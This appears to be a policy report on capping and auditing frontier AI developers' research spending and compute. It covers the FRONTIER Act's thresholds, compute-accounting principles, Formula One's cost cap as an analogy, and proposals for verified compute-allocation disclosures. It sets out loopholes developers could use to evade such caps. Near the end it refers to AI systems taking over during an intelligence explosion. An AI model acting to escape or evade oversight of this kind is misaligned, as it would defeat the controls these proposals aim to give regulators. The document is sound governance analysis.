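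The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would classify a developer that has trained a frontier model as large if, over the past 36 months, it and its affiliates had at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures" and revenue above $50 million. These expenditures are amounts paid or incurred for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. A developer would count as very large at $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor to check that they follow it. Very large ones would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation.

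The definition applies "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized", so it treats a developer that expenses a training run the same as one that spreads the cost over four years. But this creates a timing problem for a cap. Suppose a developer pays $10 billion for research chips in December and uses them for five years. The whole sum counts in December. This matters little in a test that looks back over three years. Under an annual cap, however, the developer would use up one year's allowance and then run experiments on the chips for four more years without their cost counting again. It could also buy the chips just before the cap began, so that their cost never counted.

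The bill counts only spending "attributable" to AI development but gives no method for dividing the cost of chips that serve both researchers and customers. It also counts spending on security and evaluation. This does little harm in a threshold, because a company that spends more on safety only reaches the threshold sooner. Under a cap that used the same definition, each dollar spent on testing a model for dangerous abilities would leave one dollar less for research, giving the developer a reason to cut testing.

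Zhipu's reported R&D expenses from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026 add up to about 7.5 billion yuan, a little over $1 billion. Some of that was share-based pay, and the definition does not make clear whether a grant of shares is an amount "paid or incurred". If share-based pay does not count, Zhipu might fall below the $1 billion threshold.

Counting affiliates prevents a developer from escaping the test by having a sister company do the research. But the bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", while laws of this kind usually cover direct control as well. Read literally, the definition could exclude a subsidiary the developer owns outright. This is presumably a drafting error, but under a cap, a developer's lawyers would look hard for errors like it. The bill also prints the compute threshold as "10✖26" operations, or 260, where the drafters must have meant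 10^26.

The developer itself would determine each month whether it had crossed the spending threshold. A large developer would have to file a yearly disclosure statement with the Commerce Department, which would have to list names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not spending. The penalty for operating a frontier model without a current statement would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is tiny for a company that spends billions.

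In September 2026 the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. They will take over the committee in January, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). The bill will lapse if it has not become law by the time the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, and one of them, Lori Trahan, is a Democrat.

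### The case for regulating companies by their research spending

The idea of a spending test predates the bill. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that safety laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models. It suggested covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or that plans to do so in the current one. To check planned spending, a regulator would have to see the company's budget as well as its accounts.

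One of their reasons was that training compute had become a weaker guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better when it used more compute to answer a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

They also doubted that anyone could write a lasting definition of training compute. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data, and whether to count a stretch of training twice if the run crashes and restarts. If models keep learning while customers use them, lawmakers would have to decide when training ends. If developers use one model to find a better design for the next, lawmakers would have to decide how much of the first model's compute counts toward the second. States might answer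 these questions differently, so the same model could fall under the law in one state but not in another.

Some risks come from a company's conduct rather than from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators care about a bank's overall conduct because a safe financial product can become risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the group of leading companies to change more slowly than the models, so lawmakers would have to revise the threshold less often. A high spending threshold would also exempt small companies.

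A company-wide spending total avoids many of the questions that a compute threshold raises. A crashed training run counts toward the total whether or not the final model learned anything from it, and the regulator doesn't have to decide which model it belonged to. But the regulator still has to decide which spending counts as research. The proposal's sample definition covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. A developer that trained a model on one customer's tasks could claim a narrower aim, and the regulator would have to show that the wider use was foreseeable.

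A developer could split its research among several companies so that none spent over $1 billion. The paper responds to this objection by arguing that courts and regulators can already treat linked companies as one, such as through the tests of common control in banking law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that attempts to cheat would be obvious. This is convincing for a threshold that the largest developers exceed many times over, but a developer slightly over a cap would need to hide far less spending.

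They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to smaller developers that the law does not cover. They concede that regulating the largest companies might not be enough if that happened, but argue that it would still be necessary.

### Seven principles for counting cost and compute

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) address how to count the resources used to develop a particular model, a problem the Carnegie proposal is meant to avoid. They count preparing data, training, testing and building the software around the model. They exclude staff, operations and hardware purchases, so their count is narrower than the spending a cap would cover.

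Their first principle is to count all the technical work that a developer does for a project, whether or not it left a trace in the finished model. This includes preparing data, training a "teacher" model whose outputs help to train another, and mathematically unnecessary operations that the chips performed anyway, such as multiplying by zero. It also includes discarded branches, the versions that a developer trains, tests and abandons, because the developer used them to find the version it kept. If a law counted only the final training run, developers would have a reason to move as much work as possible into earlier stages.

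Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with reported direct costs of under $6 million. They call the figure misleading because it omits the cost of the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at about $294,000, excluding the base model it started from. DeepSeek also states in its V3 report that the $6 million excludes earlier research and experiments, which probably cost a good deal more than R1's training.

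The second principle exempts models and datasets that others have released openly and the developer gets for free. Often nobody can find out what these cost, and every competitor can use them too. The exemption would give a developer a reason to publish a half-finished model and leave its cost out of the count. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released in, for example, the previous six months.

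Under the third principle, a developer may leave out work that it does only to reduce risks to society, as long as the work does not also make the model more capable. Filtering child abuse material out of training data would qualify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably not qualify, because it makes models more useful as well as better behaved. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a form an auditor could check. A cap would need a similar exemption, and the developer would gain much more from stretching it.

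The fourth principle allows reasonable estimates. A developer that pays to use another company's model can't know how many operations its queries took, but it can estimate them from the price. The fifth requires an itemised report that lists each estimate and exemption, with reasons, so that an auditor can check it. Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act makes a developer's duties depend on filing such a report. Without one, an outsider can't test the developer's conclusion that it falls below a threshold.

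The sixth principle is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that a developer who crosses either one is covered. Paying people to write training data costs a lot but uses almost no compute, while generating it with a model can be cheap but uses a lot of compute. If the law had only one threshold, a developer could switch between these methods to stay under it. SB 1047 instead required a model to exceed both thresholds, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying under either one. The FRONTIER Act also joins its tests with "and".

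The seventh principle calls for regular updates, perhaps every three or six months. The FRONTIER Act would require a review every two years and would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. That suits a law meant to follow a few leading companies as their budgets grow. But as algorithms improved, officials would have to lower the compute threshold to keep covering models of the same ability.

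### What the industry and the EU would count

The only earlier guidelines that Casper and colleagues found came from the Frontier Model Forum, which the large developers set up, in 2024. Casper and colleagues say these guidelines would count only the end-to-end training of the final model, leave out repeated computations and discarded branches, and let the method vary with the context. They accept estimates, as does the Forum.

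The Forum's approach is defensible for a compute threshold, which is meant to identify models that may be dangerous. Two identical models are equally dangerous, even if one developer succeeded at the first attempt and the other needed five. But a cap is meant to slow research, so it should also count failed experiments, which are part of research. By Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, the Forum's method would have missed most of OpenAI's research compute.

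The EU's rule, as written, is broader. Under a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the AI Act), the total includes computation used in activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before its release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed a more precise test in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the Commission that does not represent its position. A developer would count a computation if it directly updated the final model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or created inputs that depended on the model's current state.

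AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows the effect of the second condition. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move in its practice games and about 10^11 to train on that move, so counting only the training would have missed more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count the practice games too, because those games depended on how well the program played at the time.

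They would exclude a synthetic dataset that developers could reuse to train other models, although the recital lists synthetic data without that exception. Their test would also exclude abandoned branches, because these never update the final model. On this point, their proposal is closer to the Forum's than to the first of the seven principles.

They recommend that developers estimate the total in two ways. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. The parameter method uses the approximation

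C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Across 23 models, the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. At that average gap, their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 18% above the lower estimate. Under the study's proposal, developers would also not have to track in detail minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. These tolerances are reasonable when thresholds are ten times apart, but under a $10 billion cap, 20% would be $2 billion.

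A large gap between the two estimates would suggest that the developer had left something out. Regulators could also ask cloud companies how much computing a customer used, or investigate a model that performed unusually well for its declared compute. To find undeclared training runs, Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a register of large computing clusters, requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, and protecting whistleblowers. They doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new legal powers or international agreements.

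### One model under two rules

Suppose a developer trains a new model with help from a teacher model. The table shows how much compute counts under a rule that covers only the final run, as the Forum's guidelines would, and under one that covers the whole project, as Casper and colleagues propose. The threshold is 10^26 operations, and all the figures are invented.

| Work | Operations | Final-run rule | Whole-project rule |
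|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, including fine-tuning | 7.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Failed runs and discarded versions | 2.0 × 10^25 | 0 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 | 0 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 4.0 × 10^25 | 0 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| **Total** | **14.5 × 10^25** | **7.0 × 10^25** | **14.5 × 10^25** |
| Result | | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |

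A cost threshold can also give different results depending on whether it counts only the final training run or the whole project. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the final run costs about $97 million and the whole project about $201 million. SB 1047's $100 million threshold falls between the two.

The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. It does not mention failed runs, synthetic data or teacher models, so this developer could argue that its total was 7.0 × 10^25 and that the law did not apply. Adding the synthetic data, which the EU's recital lists, would bring the total to 8.5 × 10^25, far above the EU's threshold but still below 10^26. If the teacher were a free model released by another company, the whole-project total would fall to 10.5 × 10^25,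 just above 10^26.

A per-model threshold is also hard to apply if the developer uses the teacher to train three models. Counting all of the teacher's compute toward each model would count the same work three times, while dividing it equally would add only 1.3 × 10^25 operations to each. A cap on the whole company avoids this choice, because the developer would count the teacher once, along with the failed runs and the synthetic data. But if the developer also sold the teacher to customers, it could claim that training the teacher was product work, which would move more than a quarter of the project's compute outside the cap.

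## The Formula One cost cap

Formula One, the leading world championship for single-seat racing cars, has capped its teams' spending since 2021. Much of the money goes on engineering because each team designs its own car. Several teams belong to groups that also sell road cars or engineering services, so the sport's governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), has to decide which engineering work counts as racing and look for racing work that a team has moved elsewhere. A regulator of AI research would similarly have to decide which work counts as AI research and look for research that a developer has moved elsewhere.

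### What the cap covers

The cap was $145 million in its first year, according to *Red Bull handed $7m fine, aero testing reduction for cost cap breach*. The current rules, the FIA's *Section D* (2026), set it at $215 million for 2026, plus $1.8 million for each race beyond 24. Formula One History's *F1 2026* puts the increase at $80 million, but attributes part of it to costs the cap previously excluded. Engine makers have a separate cap of $190 million.

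A team starts from the total costs in its accounts and subtracts a long list of exclusions. It leaves out the pay of its drivers and of its three other highest-paid people, along with marketing, legal work, property costs, and flights and hotels for races. It also leaves out the engines it buys, up to a maximum price, and staff bonuses, up to a limit.

The rules override some of the accounting choices that make AI companies' R&D figures hard to compare. A team must count all research and development in the year it does the work, even if its accounts spread the cost over later years. It must count depreciation on equipment in equal yearly amounts, down to zero. Section D does not fix the number of years, so a team could still gain by assuming its equipment will last longer. But if a team wrote off equipment early, between 2023 and 2025, and uses it for racing from 2026 onwards, the section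 requires it to add the early write-off back to its costs. An AI cap would need a similar rule for chips that a developer bought just before the cap began.

### How the FIA checks the figure

Each team submits figures for the first four months of the year by 30 June, and full-year figures, with a reconciliation to its audited accounts, by the following 31 March. The audit firm that signs those accounts must also report on whether the cost cap submission is complete and accurate, and the FIA must approve the firm. A cap on AI research spending would need this kind of special audit.

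The team principal, chief executive, finance chief, technical director and a representative of the team's ultimate owner all sign the submission. The technical director probably knows what the engineers were working on, which the finance chief may not. The FIA can suspend a signatory who should have known the declaration was untrue.

The rules cover a team's whole corporate group, including any party with significant influence over it, to stop the team from hiding costs in a sister company. This influence test is broader than the FRONTIER Act's test, which depends on control. The team must add companies to its report, starting with the biggest spender, until the report covers at least 98% of its racing costs. It must then add the remaining racing costs as charges or adjustments.

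Teams have to keep their records, including employees' emails, for the previous five reporting periods. The FIA can demand documents, copy data from electronic devices and hire outside specialists to compare the teams' accounts and look for anomalies. Rival teams can file complaints. Once the FIA has notified a team of an apparent breach, the team can't use new estimates or judgements to lower its total.

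Penalties depend on the size of the overspend. For a minor breach, which is below 2% of the cap, a team faces a fine and possibly a reprimand, a loss of championship points, less testing or a lower cap in later years. For a material breach, which is 2% or more, an independent panel must fine the team and deduct points, and can exclude it from the championship. A team that admits a minor breach can settle with the FIA, and the settlement can't include a loss of points. In 2021, the threshold for a material breach was 5%.

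### Red Bull's overspend in 2021

Red Bull thought it had finished 2021 about £3.7 million below the cap. The FIA found that the team had wrongly excluded or adjusted £5.6 million of costs, which put it over the cap. The figures below come from Nextgen-Auto's *Official*, Motorsport Week (2022), Formula 1's *Red Bull enter Agreement with FIA over breach of 2021 Financial Regulations* and Autosport.

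| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Costs that Red Bull reported | £114,293,000 |
| Costs wrongly excluded or adjusted | £5,607,000 |
| Corrected total | £119,900,000 |
| Cap, converted to pounds | £118,036,000 |
| Overspend | £1,864,000 (1.6%) |
| Tax credit that Red Bull had not applied correctly | £1,431,348 |
| Overspend if it had applied the credit correctly | £432,652 (0.37%) |

The £5.6 million covered 13 areas. According to F1i, these included social security contributions, apprenticeship levies, the cost of using the engines, and a clerical error in charges from Red Bull Powertrains, the group's engine company. Catering was another, and the 2026 rules now exclude it. Most of these items have little to do with a car's speed, but a team that leaves them out of its total can spend that much more on engineering.

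The FIA found no evidence of bad faith or concealment, and noted that this was its first review under a very complex set of rules. The team had professional accountants and still understated its costs by almost 5% of the total it reported. The same proportion of a $10 billion cap on AI research would be about $490 million.

Red Bull settled on 26 October 2022, almost ten months after the 2021 reporting year ended. Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty* reports that the team accepted a $7 million fine and a 10% cut in its aerodynamic testing for 12 months. At the exchange rate used for the cap, the fine was about three times the overspend. Under the 2026 rules, such a fine does not count toward the cap, so a rich team could pay it without spending less on engineering.

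Red Bull's driver Max Verstappen kept the 2021 title, which he had won on the last lap of the last race. According to Motor Sport's *Red Bull hit with $7m fine and reduced aero testing*, the runner-up, Lewis Hamilton, said he could have been champion if his team, Mercedes, had been able to spend £300,000 more on its car. Hamilton was not a neutral judge, but even the smaller figure for Red Bull's overspend was more than £300,000. Red Bull went on to win 21 of the 22 races in 2023, with the testing cut in force for most of the year. Nobody knows how much faster its car would have been without the cut.

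Aston Martin also broke the 2021 rules, by filing inaccurate accounts rather than by overspending. Motor Sport's *What is Formula 1's cost cap?* reports that all ten teams complied in 2022 and 2023. The engine makers came under their own cap in 2023, and two of them, Honda and Alpine, committed procedural breaches that year. The review of the 2023 accounts took five months, according to the FIA. Teams and engine makers both made mistakes in their first year under a cap, which suggests that early errors came partly from unfamiliar rules. Clean reviews are weaker evidence that nobody was hiding work, because a well-hidden project would also pass review.

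### Shared staff, related companies and side projects

Many companies divide a shared cost in proportion to use. If an engineer splits her time equally between a racing car and a yacht, half her salary goes to each project. The FIA's general rule is stricter, and lets a team exclude a cost only if the team would not have incurred it without the other work and can identify it "without apportionment". On a plain reading, the engineer's whole salary counts toward the cap.

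The FIA lets teams apportion costs in a few cases, including staff who also work on engines, parts for other teams or official FIA projects, as well as utility bills and the maintenance of shared buildings and equipment. The team must prove its share of the cost to the FIA's satisfaction. If its records are poor, the full cost counts toward the cap.

When a team buys from a related party, it must count the higher of the price it paid and the fair value, which is the price independent buyers and sellers would have agreed on that date. A discount therefore doesn't reduce the amount counted, and neither does a free transfer, because the rule applies "regardless of whether a price has been charged". The rule also covers barter and purchases from other teams. If a supplier gives a team a low price because the supplier also does business with the team's owner, that deal counts as a related-party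 transaction too. In the invented example of a developer that buys $9 billion of compute for $7.2 billion, the full $9 billion would count if the regulator could prove that value.

The rules also adjust for wage differences between countries, so that the cap does not penalise a team for its location. A team in a country where average wages are 25% above the average for the teams' countries can count $50 million of local pay as $40 million, though pay above $250,000 per person does not qualify for the adjustment. An AI cap could use the same method for developers that pay different prices for the same chips.

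Knowledge is harder to value than a part or a salary. By 2023, Ferrari, Mercedes, Red Bull, Aston Martin and McLaren all had engineering divisions outside Formula One, according to The Race's *How FIA's trying to close an F1 team 'side project' loophole*. Autosport reports that these divisions worked on road cars, bicycles and America's Cup yachts. It also reports that some people suspected teams of using them to gain racing knowledge outside the cap and pass it to their Formula One operations free of charge.

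The FIA responded with a directive called TD45, which it sent to teams in May 2023 and backdated to 1 January, according to RaceFans' *FIA clarifies F1's budget cap regulations through TD45 update* (2023). Teams could continue their side projects, but they could no longer bring intellectual property from these projects into the racing team unless the work counted toward the cap.

The 2026 rules add a clawback. If a project stops qualifying as non-racing work, the team must add the costs it excluded over the previous two years to the current year's total. A team that had spent $3 million a year on such a project would have $6 million less for its car. However, the FIA can apply the clawback only if it finds out that the project no longer qualifies. Copying a design file may leave a record, but an engineer who remembers what worked on a yacht can use the idea on a car without leaving one.

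From 2027, the FIA will rely more on separating staff. A team will be able to exclude racing staff's pay for non-racing work from the cap only if they do that work in a separate location and on separate IT systems, with some exceptions. Separation rules will also apply to teams with close ties. Nikolas Tombazis, the FIA's director for single-seat racing, says in The Race's *F1's clampdown on A/B teams revealed* that the aim is to stop such teams from sharing designs. If an employee breaks the separation rules, the team will have to add three times that person's pay to its costs under the cap in 2027, and six times in 2028, on top of any salary already counted.

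### Limits on wind tunnels and simulation

The FIA also limits how much a team can test the airflow around its car, whatever the testing costs. Teams test scale models in wind tunnels and simulate airflow on computers, a method called computational fluid dynamics (CFD). The FIA's *Section F* (2026) divides the year into six periods of eight to ten weeks. The standard allowance in each period is 320 wind-tunnel runs and 80 hours with the wind on, plus 2,000 new car shapes and 6 million units of compute for CFD.

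The champions get 70% of the standard testing allowance. The share rises by five percentage points for each place in the standings, up to 115% for teams in tenth place or lower. The 10% cut in Red Bull's testing therefore reduced its share from 70% to 63%.

The formula for CFD compute is

AUh = (NCU × NSS × CCF) / 3600,

where AUh is the number of units used, NCU is the number of processor cores, NSS is the running time in seconds and CCF is the clock speed in gigahertz. A two-hour simulation on 4,000 cores at 3 gigahertz uses 24,000 units. A team on the standard allowance could run 250 of these in one period, and the champions could run 175.

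Each team must name the computers it will use for this work and declare their location, processor model, number of cores and speed. It can't declare a speed below the manufacturer's standard figure, and it must count the time that processors spend passing data to each other. It reports its use within 14 days of the end of each period. It must store the exact car shape used in each simulation for two years and take time-stamped pictures of every wind-tunnel run. Work by an affiliate or contractor counts against the same allowance if the team receives the results.

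This is a working audit of research compute, but it measures only the stage in which a computer solves the equations for the airflow. Teams can prepare simulations and analyse the results, including with machine learning, without using their compute allowance. The formula also treats two cores at the same clock speed as equal, though a newer one may do more work in each cycle. The FIA says it will revise the limits periodically as CFD advances, and plans to allow graphics chips from 2028. AI developers change their chips and methods faster, so a regulator would have to update its formula more often.

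Limiting physical inputs as well as money has several advantages. The cost cap lets teams divide their budgets as they choose, so without the testing limits a team could spend far more of its budget on aerodynamics. A team with cheap electricity or its own wind tunnel gets no extra testing. Testing reports also arrive about every two months, while the FIA may not finish reviewing a team's finances until the next season is nearly over. The sliding scale for testing helps weaker teams catch up, which an equal cost cap does not do.

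Testing records can also show what the work was for. The 2026 rules changed the design of the cars, and the FIA banned teams from developing the main areas of the new cars until 1 January 2025. The Race's *How F1's aero development ban for 2026 cars will work* explains that the FIA enforced the ban through the wind-tunnel and CFD rules. An inspector can tell from a stored car shape which year's car an engineer was designing, which an accountant can't tell from a wage bill. The ban exempted some brake tests as long as they didn't provide even "incidental data or knowledge" about the bodywork, according to RaceFans' *F1 teams banned from working on 2026 car designs* (2023).

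### What could carry over to AI developers

The rule on shared costs would be the most useful one to copy. A regulator could count all of a developer's compute as research except what the developer could prove it had used for something else. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on machines that only serve customers and $7 billion on a shared pool, of which $4 billion goes on research. If the regulator did not let the developer apportion the cost of the pool, the whole $7 billion would count. The developer would then have a strong reason to separate its research chips, which would make them easier to audit. But it could no longer run experiments on customer machines at quiet times of day, which would waste computing power. The regulator could avoid this waste by allowing apportionment with good logs, though it would then have to check the logs.

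The fair-value rule, the signed declarations, the special audit and the clawback would also carry over with few changes. Under the clawback, if a developer trained a model for one customer and later used the results in its general model, the regulator could count the cost of the earlier training toward the cap. The FIA's general exclusion for health and safety is narrow and covers items such as protective equipment, but teams can also exclude their work on safety projects that the FIA has named. An AI regulator could likewise exempt safety projects that it had approved in advance, rather than anything a developer called safety research.

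Some of the penalties would carry over too. A cut in next year's compute would probably worry a rich developer more than a fine. But the FIA can leave a title in place after an overspend and expect the teams to start again next season. A developer that overspent would keep the model it trained, and might use it to speed up its research before the regulator finished the audit.

The FIA's 2% threshold would be generous at the scale of AI spending. Under a $10 billion cap, a developer could overspend by almost $200 million and commit only a minor breach.

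The FIA's authority comes from its control of the championship. Teams agree to the rules when they enter, and a team that is excluded has no comparable series to join. An AI developer can train models without joining any similar scheme, and one that loses access to one country's market may still sell in others. A government could gain similar power by requiring a licence to train large models, but only over developers against which it can enforce the requirement.

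Formula One has a similar number of competitors, with 11 teams in 2026, while only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI models. However, racing teams benefit from close competition in a way that AI developers don't, because close races attract viewers. A cap saves racing teams money and would do the same for AI developers, but the leading AI developer could lose an advantage that it hopes to make permanent. That developer would be unlikely to accept a system that gave its weakest rival the most compute.

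Formula One teams also show their cars in public at every race. Rivals can study a car that suddenly becomes faster and file a complaint if they suspect cheating. A developer can keep its best model inside the company for months, so rivals may not know there is anything to complain about. The FIA also does not have to deal with governments that want some of the work kept secret. If a state paid a developer for classified research, the auditor might not be allowed to see the contract, and the regulator might belong to the same government that ordered the work.

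## Proposals to cap and audit the share of compute used for capability research

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, has made the proposal closest to a verified cap on AI R&D. The proposal would limit the share of a developer's compute that goes to capability research and have an outside auditor check that share. The developer's compute accounts would cover every job it runs on its chips, whereas Formula One's limits on simulation cover one kind of engineering calculation.

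A limit on compute avoids the pricing problems of a limit on spending. An hour on a chip counts the same whether the developer owns the chip, rents it from an investor at a discount or rents it at a high price on short notice. But the limit does not cover staff or purchased data. An auditor would also have to check both the compute used for capability research and the company's total compute, because an error in either changes the share.

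### Two minimums that leave 5%

The first version of such a cap appeared in August 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in about a week in response to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The US government would require each leading developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving no more than 5% for capability research. Developers would still earn money from most of their chips, so the rule would cost them less than an order to switch the chips off.

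These percentages leave no room for idle chips. In an example the group published later, a company has 7% of its compute idle. It could not meet both minimums if the government measured them as shares of all its compute, so the government would have to count only compute in use or set the minimums lower.

Serving customers can also produce material for training. Under the August post's proposal, developers would agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check compliance. If the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough.

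The post offers three other options. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which developers would use all their compute for customers or leave it idle. Another would let developers use a model for AI R&D only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The last would limit each company's estimated risk, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The AI Futures Project considers the risk limit the best in principle, but harder to run well and easier for a government to abuse. Because estimating risk takes judgement, a hostile official could skew an estimate against one company more easily than a compute share, which others can compare with records.

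### Why the accounts come first

In November, the group put more emphasis on reporting compute use than on capping it. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposed that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors verify the reports. He calls these reports VCAD, after the title. A company could start publishing them before anyone had agreed on a cap.

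Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI development would need accounts of how companies use their chips. For example, a rule might make a company wait before it uses a new model for research, as the speed limit in Amodei's outline for legislation does. An inspector would have to check the dates and confirm that none of the company's chips ran the model early. If a rule required approval for large training runs, the inspector would have to confirm that no unapproved run took place. A rule that required safeguards would also need these accounts, because a company could leave the safeguards off on unmonitored chips.

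The auditor therefore has to confirm that the company used the compute in its records as it claims (authentication) and that it had no other compute (completeness). Lifland thinks nearly every proposal needs both checks. He says his confidence in the overall argument is medium.

He also argues that delaying training runs is not enough. If researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, the unused improvements build up, and the next permitted run could produce a sudden jump in capability. Rivals could also steal the improvements in the meantime. A limit on all capability research would also restrict the experiments that lead to new methods. Epoch AI estimates that these experiments took up much of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

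### From a log of jobs to a published share

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published a week after Lifland's post, describes how the accounting would work. A company would first log every job it runs, recording the chip-hours, chip type, time, and person or account responsible. It would then sort the jobs into R&D, inference for customers, inference for its own use, and monitoring.

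The log for an R&D job would also identify the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs that the job itself started. An auditor could then trace an experiment back to the coding agent that launched it. This would help separate research from serving customers when both consist of running the same model. Inference logs would normally include a transcript. Some customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no transcripts, and for them the auditor would have to rely on other records, such as the account, the model and the amount of text.

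The company would then convert its chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip that many developers use. The conversion affects the result whenever the company uses different chips for research and for serving customers. Suppose a developer spends 15,000 H100-hours on capability research and 34,000 hours on newer chips for everything else. If an hour on a newer chip counts as 2.5 H100-hours, the total is 100,000 and capability research accounts for 15%. If it counts as only 2 H100-hours, the total falls to 83,000 and the share rises to 18%. Either ratio could be accurate, because a newer chip may be 2.5 times as fast at one kind of work and twice as fast at another. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use.

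Next, AI systems and human reviewers would separate capability research from other work. Dean and Larsen define capability compute as compute used for work with "any positive capabilities effects", including work that also improves safety. The main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and the company's own use of AI for these tasks. Under this definition, reinforcement learning from human feedback would count in full.

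The definition is less strict in other places. Non-capability R&D is work with "minimal" effects on capabilities, and inference for safety work may have effects that are not "significant". Two reviewers could agree that a project would make models slightly more capable but classify it differently if one applied "any" and the other applied "minimal". Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute it has assigned to another category.

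The last part of the estimate is idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new equipment not yet in use. Counting idle chips in the total makes the capability share look smaller. If a company uses 15% of all its compute for capability research and 7% is idle, that research takes up 16.1% of its working compute. The rule would also have to specify which chips belong in the total. Alphabet runs AI chips for search and advertising, so a cap of 15% of all its compute would allow much more research than a cap of 15% of the compute it uses for its most advanced models.

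The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. The report would explain the method, give an estimated error rate, and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects the company had classified as non-capability work, sampled at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

Such a sample could be quite effective at finding misclassified work. Suppose a company reports that 11% of its compute went to non-capability R&D, but one percentage point of that was really capability research. If all 30 draws come from this category, the chance that at least one lands on the misclassified work is 1 − (10/11)^30, or about 94%. Readers would still have to recognise the work from its description, and the sample could not include jobs missing from the log.

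The reports would be more credible if false ones had legal consequences. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later put them in financial disclosures or submit them under a regulation with strong penalties. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully themselves, to avoid signing something untrue.

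A third party would verify each report. The evaluators that Anthropic has promised to embed could do this if their remit included compute accounts. *AI #197*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that OpenAI has also announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators.

### An example before and after a cap

Dean and Larsen illustrate the disclosure with an invented company. The version they posted on the group's blog a day later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), shows how the same company might divide its compute after moving much of it away from capability research.

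| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| **Capability total** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers (models that check for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capability R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1% in the second column is the 20% total minus the 19% for R&D. The starting point is realistic, since it matches the outside estimate for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, although that estimate includes safety research.

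When a company trains on customers' conversations, or on paraphrases of them, the compute that produced the conversations counts toward the capability total, even though customers paid for it. This rule replaces the August ban on using customer data with a deduction from the company's allowance.

Timing could complicate this, because a company might serve a customer in March and decide in September to train on the conversation. The March report would then have understated capability compute. The company would have to correct that report or, as under Formula One's clawback, add the amount to the September figure. Fortnightly reports would make such corrections common.

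In the second column, compute for customers is about two and a half times what it was, and the company would need enough demand to use it. Anthropic was paying extra for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, so it might have found buyers easily, but a developer with fewer customers would have to leave chips idle or give more compute to safety work.

### How much a 15% cap would slow progress

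Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year if it started in January 2027, only about six weeks after they published the estimate. By that term they mean a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress becomes far faster than before. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and that governments should use the time to set up a longer-lasting policy.

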